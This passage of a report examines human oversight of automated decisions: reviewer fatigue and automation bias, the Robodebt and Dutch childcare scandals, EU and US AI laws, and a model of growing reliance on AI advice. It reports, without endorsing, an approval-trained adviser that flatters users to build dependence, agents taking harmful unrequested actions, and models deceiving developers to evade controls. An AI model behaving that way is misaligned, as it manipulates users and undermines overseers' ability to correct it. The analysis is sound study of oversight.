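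Other evidence suggests that experts resist automation bias better than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. An experienced caseworker with enough time may therefore do well. The risk is that an office makes the approver's job like that of the online workers, with hundreds of quick judgments about strangers and no feedback on the outcomes.

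### Being free to refuse

Rejecting an AI's decision usually takes more effort than approving it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of extra effort by requiring half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Those participants rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The effect was small, and overall accuracy hardly changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a benefits office, the extra effort could be much larger if approving a decision takes one click and rejecting it means writing a justification and missing a target.

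A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who liked it.

Some reviewers have no power to refuse. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists common but mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. A reviewer without these has only pseudo-options, the position Sterz and colleagues described.

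### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. *Better together*, a legal analysis of oversight and fairness, explains that the article aims mainly to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a decision, and to intervene while the system is running.

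Article 14 covers all four of the reviewer's tasks and requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this bias as a legal problem in its own right. Awareness is a weak protection, because a caseworker with 30 seconds for each claim can understand automation bias and still have no time to open the file. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum caseload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar criticism of oversight rules in general, which list what overseers must do but rarely address whether anyone could do it at every decision.

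### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They claim that someone has to supervise agents as they work, because developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. The user has to pursue their own goal, approve individual steps and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed some tests. The more they do this, the less they practise the judgment they need to notice a serious mistake.

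Training could make this worse, even if no developer intends it. Developers often use approvals as evidence that an agent did well. A tired reviewer tends to approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on those approvals would produce agents whose output sounds more confident and is easier to skim. The next reviewer would then have even less reason to stop and think.

This position paper draws on other people's research, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. Controlled experiments support the short-term effects on attention and judgment. The evidence for lasting decline is thinner and includes programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown it happening.

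Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These replies show that overseeing an agent is harder than judging search results, but people may still be able to learn to do it.

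Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, and they propose some tools of this kind themselves. But people need attention and judgment to use an explanation, and long sessions reduce both. An explanation can also be wrong, or can bias reviewers toward the first answer they see. Better software would not help much if a reviewer had to approve actions all day or did not know the subject.

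The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that the law requires oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce well-aligned AI, because users prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. Users in *Who's in Charge?* rated distorted conversations highly, which supports this doubt. Anthropic's test of its automated check suggests a weaker form of the objection, that AI may take over routine approvals while people keep other kinds of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgment.

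### How experienced users supervise agents

Experienced users of AI agents supervise them differently from beginners, as would be expected if people can adapt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

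Oversight may weaken as users become more familiar with AI agents. As users gained experience, full automatic approval doubled, while interruptions rose by only four percentage points. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

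Anthropic favors the interpretation that supervision becomes better targeted. People who review each action before it runs can refuse it then, so they seldom need to interrupt. If they let the agent run without approving each step, they have to watch for trouble and step in, so more interruptions could be a sign of active monitoring. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

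The February figures don't show which of these readings is right, because they measure what users did, not how many errors they caught. Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also differ from new ones, since people who distrusted the agent could have given up before they had much experience.

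Anthropic's August article compared harm directly in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical. The comparison also leaves out people who approve everything with no check at all, so it does not show that their practice is safe.

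*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real conversations with coding agents, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. Even users who left all the coding to the agent did this. Reviewing finished work suits programming because a programmer can usually restore the earlier version of a file. It suits a benefits office less well, because a claimant may have missed a rent payment by the time anyone objects to a wrong refusal.

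### How much one reviewer can check

The invented office's 10,000 claims a month come to about 480 each working day. Suppose one reviewer has 240 minutes a day to approve the system's decisions. That allows about 30 seconds for each claim, whereas a caseworker used to decide about five claims a day. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, it makes an average of 9.6 errors a day.

Suppose the reviewer, working at that speed, catches 20% of the errors they see. They would catch 1.9 errors a day and miss 7.7. An error would come up every 25 minutes on average, but they would notice one only about every two hours.

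The reviewer could instead spend the same 240 minutes a day on the 60 riskiest claims, at four minutes each. If these claims contain 60% of all the errors and closer reading catches 90% of the errors in them, the reviewer would catch 5.2 errors a day.

| Daily review in the invented office | Claims read | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every claim | 480 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
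| Four minutes on the 60 riskiest | 60 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Four minutes on 60 random claims | 60 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Four minutes on every claim, with eight reviewers | 480 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The gain depends on knowing which claims are risky. Sixty claims are an eighth of the day's total, so if the office picked them at random, they would contain only about an eighth of the errors, and the reviewer would catch fewer errors than by skimming every claim. At these detection rates, closer reading catches more errors only if the 60 claims contain at least 22% of them. An office that ranked claims by the system's own confidence might not reach 22%, because the reviewer would never see the system's confident mistakes. The monthly sample of 1,000 decisions would show how many errors the ranking had missed.

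Reviewers can also change decisions that were right. A reviewer who skims all 480 claims sees about 470 correct decisions. If the reviewer wrongly changed 1% of those, they would create 4.7 new errors a day while removing 1.9, and the office would do better without the review. At the same 1% rate, a reviewer who spent four minutes on each of the 60 riskiest claims would create about half an error a day. An office that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch will not notice these new errors.

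### Remedies and the evidence for them

A reviewer can record their own answer before seeing the AI's. This should prevent anchoring and leaves a record that the office can study later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, but they also report early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. The pathology experiment gives only limited support. Experts who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, but all 28 had made an estimate two weeks earlier, and the AI still influenced their later ones. Because every expert made an initial estimate, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

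Forming a view before seeing the system's answer also takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. If caseworkers in the hypothetical office decided every claim themselves first, the office would need its whole original workforce, so the method makes sense only for a small share of claims.

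Rotation moves people between approving the AI's decisions and doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators evidently wanted to, since managers at one plant she knew of had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who took a task back from the automation for ten minutes became better at noticing its failures afterwards. This is direct evidence for rotation, but it comes from a laboratory task lasting a couple of hours, not from months of office work.

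If each of the hypothetical office's 100 caseworkers decided ten claims a month without seeing the system's answer, they would complete the monthly sample of 1,000 that the office already needs. They would also stay in practice, which matters if the office ever has to take the work back.

Giving people fewer but harder reviews has the most evidence behind it, though none of it is conclusive. The testers who had already answered 50 requests caught far fewer dangerous commands than those at the start of a session. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. This gap shows that the same users are willing to refuse when the question seems worth their time. It does not measure how well they catch errors, because a plan gives them more to disagree with and many of the rejections probably reflect preferences rather than mistakes in the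 plan.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the organisation state which actions need no approval, let software check whatever requires no judgment, and present related actions together as one finished piece of work. Breaks and shorter shifts help with the remaining fatigue. They also advise removing targets that reward speed and giving the reviewing to someone who does not benefit from approval. Planted errors, like those suggested for the monthly sample, can show whether reviewers are still reading.

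All of these measures ration human attention, to the disadvantage of people whose cases nobody reads. In the hypothetical office, the system alone would decide 420 claims a day and get nearly four of them wrong. The claimants would get a human decision only if they appealed or if someone later examined the office's work.

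## Review by audits, incident reports, appeals and courts

In the last stage of the benefits office example, most claimants receive a decision that no person has read. They depend on *institutional review*, in which people outside the daily work examine a single decision or the whole system. An appeal officer might read one refusal, and an auditor might study a year of them. Reviews start for different reasons, and only some reviewers can force the office to change anything.

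| Kind of review | What starts it | Who usually sees the result | Whether the reviewer can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before adoption | A proposal to introduce or change a system | Managers or ministers | Yes, by refusing |
| Periodic audit | A date in the calendar | The organisation, and sometimes a regulator or the public | Rarely; auditors recommend |
| Incident report | An event that fits a legal definition | A regulator, often in confidence | Only if the regulator has separate powers |
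| Individual appeal | One person disputes one decision | That person and the office | Yes, but only in that case |
| Ombudsman's investigation | Complaints, or the ombudsman's own initiative | The agency and usually the public | No; an ombudsman recommends |
| Court case | Someone affected sues | The public | Yes, and the ruling can govern later cases |
| Legislative inquiry or new law | Enough politicians take an interest | The public | Yes, by changing the law |

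Only periodic audits happen whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Approval depends on someone recognising that a change needs it, and incident reports, appeals and court cases usually depend on someone noticing harm.

An appeal can also correct a decision without fixing its cause. The invented office's faulty update wrongly refuses 100 people a month. If one in ten of them appeals and five appeal officers share the work, each officer sees and corrects two of these cases a month. The other 90 people do not get their money. The fault continues until someone counts the successful appeals and notices that they share a cause.

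### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme went through nearly all of these kinds of review. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated process to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The process applied a fixed formula written by people and did not use machine learning.

Robodebt was a deliberate policy with a known starting date, so it was not fully a gradual pathway. But it did its harm one debt at a time, and no single debt forced anyone to reconsider the scheme. Reviewers only had to compare one formula with one law, which is easier than reviewing a slowly changing AI system, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by a former judge, established how that happened.

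Australian law generally based each welfare payment on what the person earned that fortnight, but the tax office supplied income figures for the whole year. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to explain the difference or face a debt.

For example, someone might earn $26,000 in half a year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. The person correctly reported no income while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of those fortnights.

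Suppose, using invented rates to keep the arithmetic simple, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. At an averaged income of $1,000 a fortnight, the person would have been entitled to only $50, so the formula gives an overpayment of $450. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a $5,850 debt for someone who owes nothing. A check of the annual totals would not find the mistake, because the averaged income still adds up to $26,000.

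According to an expert writing on Austaxpolicy, an Australian policy site, many people without standard full-time jobs were most exposed because averaging assumes steady earnings, which they lack. Students were particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

People could avoid a false debt by proving what they had earned, but they might have to do so for years as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. The department later reported that about 80% of its letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. That rate was weak evidence that the debts were accurate, because people who failed to disprove the averaged figure also received a debt.

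### The warnings before approval

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. In late 2014, Social Services lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services also found that year that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

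In January 2015, Social Services strongly advised against the proposal. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its draft brief to ministers. In the final version, it still advised the social services minister that the law would have to change. But the paper that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging, and stated that no legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

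The committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015 as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. Its members had the authority and the practical ability to stop the scheme before it harmed anyone, but most of them did not have the information to understand what they were approving. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

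Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was steady. This precedent made the scheme easier to defend, because officials could describe averaging as a long-standing practice even after it had become a routine way of raising debts. Robodebt resembles a gradual pathway in that an exception became the normal procedure but kept the same name.

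### Tribunals that could cancel only one debt

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the department's decision. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases, some as early as 2016, in which the tribunal, because the department had used averaging, was not satisfied that the debt was accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but without considering the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful.

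On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the Robodebt scheme was unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister answering questions in parliament, gives the date and describes the government's response as "Nothing. Just nothing."

The department neither appealed nor changed its method. An appeal could have led to a ruling with wider force, but by accepting each defeat, it had to correct only one person's debt and could keep using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level welfare decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily learn that someone had already won with the same argument. The 431 decisions were about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt.

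The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that the departments alert senior officials to rulings with wider consequences. Both measures would make appeals a source of evidence about the whole system.

The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them. Officials may have reviewed the individual cases, but neither department carried out a substantive review of how the scheme raised debts.

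### The Ombudsman's investigation of 2017

By January 2017, critics were attacking the scheme daily in the press, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an investigation. The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on the scheme's use of averaging, which the department had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head had work on the advice stopped because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated her and five others and did not find that she had engaged in corrupt conduct.

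Social Services still had its advice from 2014, but the Royal Commission found that a senior official did not mention it when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that the official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

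The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised parts of the scheme but did not call averaging unlawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission decided that the investigation "did more harm than good". Supporters of the scheme could then answer critics by citing an independent review.

The department's deception only partly explains why the Ombudsman did not call for an end to robodebt. In InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), a former senior official from the Ombudsman's office said the office would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if it had received the legal advice in the documents she was shown. But the Royal Commission also criticised the acting Ombudsman, who had not tried to get the legal question resolved and had left a draft passage about it out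 of the report.

In 2017, Human Services renamed the online programme and added a manual step before a debt could be calculated by averaging. These changes addressed some complaints about how the system worked but left the unlawful method in place. In late 2016, Parliament had passed a law that removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts and allowed officials, in some circumstances, to stop debtors from leaving the country.

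The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. It attributed this failure largely to pressure for savings. The government had promised $1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained the scheme, and senior staff were reluctant to deliver bad news.

### The court case that ended the scheme

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a government lawyer advised in March that the robodebt scheme was probably unlawful. The department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling, and kept using averaging to calculate other people's debts.

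Another claimant, Deanna Amato, also sued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with welfare law. The government conceded that it could not defend Amato's case and, as Carney (2020) recounts, abandoned the scheme the next morning, 19 November. Eight days later the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that averaged tax data could not establish that Amato owed a debt. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2021) reproduces the order's terms.

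The scheme ended 32 months after Carney's first decision and about five years after the first legal advice. The tribunal had already examined the same legal problem, but the government could ignore its reasoning in the next case, which would have been much harder to do with a public ruling from the Federal Court. Getting such a ruling depended on someone being willing to sue, and the Masterton case shows how an agency can avoid a judgment by giving that one person what they want.

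Beach (2026) approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking their tax refunds or deducting money from later benefits.

The government cancelled the averaged debts and promised to repay what it had collected. A class action led to a further settlement of about $112 million in 2021. In 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission, which made public thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility.

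The court approved a second settlement in June 2026, worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered. Eligible claimants can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Beach expected the last individual payments by July 2028, although government lawyers had detected the problem in 2014 and the government had halted the scheme in 2019.

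The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. One was to place a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman are now in place. Another was to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. In March 2026, the independent member of parliament Chaney was still calling for a law to govern such decisions (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

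### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Courts do not always provide the check they eventually provided in Australia. The Dutch tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, often demanding a whole year's money back because of a small mistake. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict approach for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

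Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system included a risk-scoring model trained on past cases. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, and foreign nationality could raise an applicant's score. The officials did not know why a particular family had scored highly, so they could not easily tell whether the reason was a good one.

The model selected people for scrutiny, but officials and courts applied the rules that ruined them, so a review of the model alone would have missed much of the harm. The model was also harder to review than Australia's Robodebt formula. A lawyer could read that formula and see the legal problem, but a learned model may combine many factors, and someone has to compare its results for different groups to find out whether it treats them fairly.

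### Whether current laws would detect slow harm

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering harm that has no distinct incident. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must do this *post-market monitoring* even if nothing has gone wrong. It is separate from the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

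Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If a benefits system slowly began to refuse more people from one ethnic group, that could become reportable without any dramatic event, once someone had connected the system to a breach. A general rise in errors from 2% to 5% might not qualify. If the system's decisions stayed accurate and lawful, providers would not have to report that caseworkers were gradually losing the ability to decide claims.

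Lawmakers have postponed the rules that give these duties most of their practical effect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their main requirements.

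The monitoring and reporting articles are in a different chapter, with an original starting date of 2 August 2026. They may therefore already be legally in effect, but they cover little until the high-risk classification takes effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive serious incident reports directly.

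California, New York and Illinois have laws for *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. These laws do not regulate a benefits office that only uses such a model. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit.

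All three laws require developers to report incidents, which they define as distinct events. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a system. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers in New York must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

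Slow harm is hard to report as an incident. New York's reporting form must include the date of the incident, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Nobody could supply a date for a loss of human authority that took six years. The Illinois deadline starts only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it never starts for a change that nobody notices.

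California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower still. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, it covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Robodebt's unlawful claims exceeded US$1 billion at then-current exchange rates, but they were spread over about 433,000 people, at an average of about A$4,070 each. Even if a frontier model had run such a scheme, a lawyer would have had to argue that all of it was one incident. The definition also covers only certain ways that AI can cause harm, and unlawful debt collection does not resemble any of them.

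Some duties in these laws apply even when no incident has occurred. Large developers in Illinois must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says these are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California requires similar summaries. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers in that state must review their safety plans every year. These duties give people a regular occasion to notice slow change, but only if they treat it as part of catastrophic risk.

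The Illinois audits are the strongest periodic check in the three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, and that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor must explain any failure to comply and recommend improvements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must keep each report for the life of the model plus five years, which would let a later reviewer compare audits from different years.

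The auditors will examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. A developer could follow its safety plan perfectly while its customers came to depend on its models, and the auditors could correctly report no violation. Auditors can find slow harm only if someone has decided in advance that the audit should measure it.

Access to the results is also limited. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state will publish a summary report from 2027. In Illinois, developers must publish some account of each audit within 30 days. Skadden says they must also send the report to the state, while Crowell & Moring say they must provide it on request. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full report might help someone attack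 a model. But secrecy can also do harm, as in Robodebt, where the evidence that would have settled the argument stayed inside two departments for years.

### Reporting events and renewing approvals

Lawmakers have good reasons for basing duties on events. A company can tell its staff what to report, and a regulator can prove that a report was late by comparing two dates. It is much harder to prove that a company failed to think carefully enough about its customers' growing dependence. Event reports also help a small regulator focus on urgent cases, which could be lost among thousands of reports of minor changes.

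Incident reports can miss a slow change because it may never produce an event to report. Suppose the invented office must report any month in which wrong decisions rise by at least 100 from the month before. The faulty update that wrongly refuses 100 people a month would trigger a report at once. The slow rise, in which each month has five more wrong decisions than the last, would never trigger one. After five years, the office would have made 9,150 extra wrong decisions without having to report any of them.

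An approval that expires would force a decision even if no event prompted one. Suppose the invented office may use its system for two years, and can renew the approval only if the average error rate over the previous 12 months was no higher than 2.5%. With the slow rise in errors, the average for the second year would be about 2.9%, so the approval would lapse after 1,500 extra errors unless the office corrected the problem first. Like the baseline in monitoring, the limit has to stay the same from one renewal to the next.

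An expiring approval also requires the people who want to keep a system to show that it still works, whereas a permanent one lets the system continue until its critics have gathered enough evidence and support to stop it. In 2017 Robodebt's critics had to prove that the scheme was unlawful while the departments held the legal advice. The Royal Commission later recommended attaching legal advice to new budget proposals. If the scheme had needed renewal in 2017 under the same requirement, ministers would have received the 2014 warning before deciding whether to approve it again.

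Ministers might have renewed the scheme anyway. Officials who were willing to mislead the Ombudsman could have misled ministers again, and a renewed approval would have given the scheme more legitimacy. Renewals can become a formality, particularly when the managers who chose a system also decide whether to keep it. They also cost money, and an office with dozens of minor tools could spend more time renewing those than examining the few tools that matter.

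EU law already makes some approvals expire. When an outside body certifies a high-risk AI system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and extending it requires a new assessment. But providers of most stand-alone systems, including those that decide benefits, assess their own compliance and have no certificate to renew. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification to the system. The slow rise in the invented office would not require a new assessment, because only the claimants' circumstances changed.

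An office's growing reliance on a system is a reason to require periodic renewal instead of a single approval, but it also makes each renewal harder to refuse. After two years, the hypothetical office may have too few caseworkers to decide 10,000 claims a month, so a reviewer who found serious faults might still let the system continue. The first renewal should therefore come early, perhaps after six months, while most of the caseworkers are still there. Each renewal could also require the office to show that its staff can still decide a sample of claims without the system.

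## How delegation grows and weakens human checks

An office can come to depend on an AI system without anyone deciding that it should. In the hypothetical benefits office, caseworkers get used to following the system's suggestions, and the more often the system is right, the less they gain by checking it. Managers who need to save time and money then cut the remaining checks.

### Reliance that grows with use

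Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that people may ignore an AI system's advice less and less over time. Their freedom to ignore it is why a system that can only give advice looks safe. For example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check the first few routes, find them right and stop checking. A year later they may follow every turn and be unable to find the way alone, even though they could have ignored any single instruction.

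Oberman models this with an equation for reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice without independent judgement:

e_{t+1} = (1 - d)e_t + n(1 - e_t)

Here e_t is reliance in week t, n measures how strongly the advice builds reliance, and d measures how fast reliance fades. The growth term applies only to decisions the person still makes alone, so growth slows as fewer of these remain.

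Suppose caseworkers in the invented office start with no reliance, and that n is 0.05 and d is 0.01. Reliance reaches 5% after one week, 44% after twelve and 80% after a year, and eventually levels off at 83%. It fades much more slowly than it grows. If the advice stopped building reliance after that year, reliance would take about 69 weeks to fall by half.

Managers who check reliance against a limit only once would miss this growth. If they set the limit at 10% and measured reliance in the second week, they would find 9.7% and approve the system. A week later, reliance would be 14%.

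Oberman proves a more general result about a rule that forbids any single message from shifting a person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every message satisfies this rule, because advice can only affect the decisions in which the person follows it, yet reliance keeps rising. A figure certified at launch therefore can't guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss of control unless it accounts for how long people will use the system.

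### An adviser that gains from reliance

Reliance can grow by accident, but training a system to win approval can also reward it for making users dependent. In Oberman's simplest example, an adviser chooses between the most helpful kind of answer, which builds no reliance, and another kind, which might flatter the user. The second kind earns 0.1 units less approval but closes 1% of the gap between current and full reliance. Users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so each percentage point of reliance adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser gives approval in each round 95% of the weight it had in the round before.

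In a 15-round conversation, a flattering first answer gains the adviser 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, after discounting. This is less than the 0.1 it loses by flattering, so its best policy is to be as helpful as possible throughout. In a 16-round conversation, the gain is 0.102, and the best policy begins with flattery. If the conversation has no limit, the best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until it reaches about 47%, and then give only the most helpful answers.

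The adviser has the same goal in all these cases. A developer who tested it only in conversations of up to 15 rounds would see nothing wrong and might then release it in a service that retains memory of its users for years.

Oberman also examines two safeguards that continue after launch. A *cap* keeps reliance from rising above a fixed level, however long people use the system. The invented office could have caseworkers decide 40% of claims without seeing the system's suggestion, which would keep reliance at or below 60%. This limits how much control the caseworkers can lose, but the adviser can still gain by building reliance up to the cap. Even a low cap can permit serious losses when decisions have lasting effects. For someone who looks about ten rounds ahead, Oberman's bound at 5% reliance still allows a loss of up to half the total value.

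A *reset* returns reliance to a starting level at regular intervals, for example by deleting the system's memory of the user. If resets are frequent enough, building reliance is never worthwhile. But a reset does not limit how far reliance rises between resets, and it does little for users who start each session already trusting the system. Deleting the system's memory would also leave a caseworker's habits unchanged. At the rates assumed for the invented office, taking the system away for four weeks would lower reliance only from 80% to 77%. Neither a cap nor a reset reverses decisions the advice has already influenced.

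These results depend on strong assumptions. In each round of the model, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done without it. Real people also use advice to form their own plans. A driver who sees a suggested detour may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model treats reliance as a single number, although someone may trust an assistant on spelling but not on medicine. It leaves out changes in what people want and loss of skill through disuse. Its assumption that more dependent users give better ratings is also untested.

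The equation may make growth look too certain, because in the model even a badly wrong answer never lowers reliance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study in which people described how they oversee AI, one participant recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist. The participant said the failure "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check more. If mistakes that people notice often have this effect, reliance will rise and fall instead of climbing steadily, though unnoticed mistakes would not slow its growth.

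A person can also rely heavily on an adviser without being harmed. In one of Oberman's cases, the adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing while this continues, but could not secure the same result if the advice changed.

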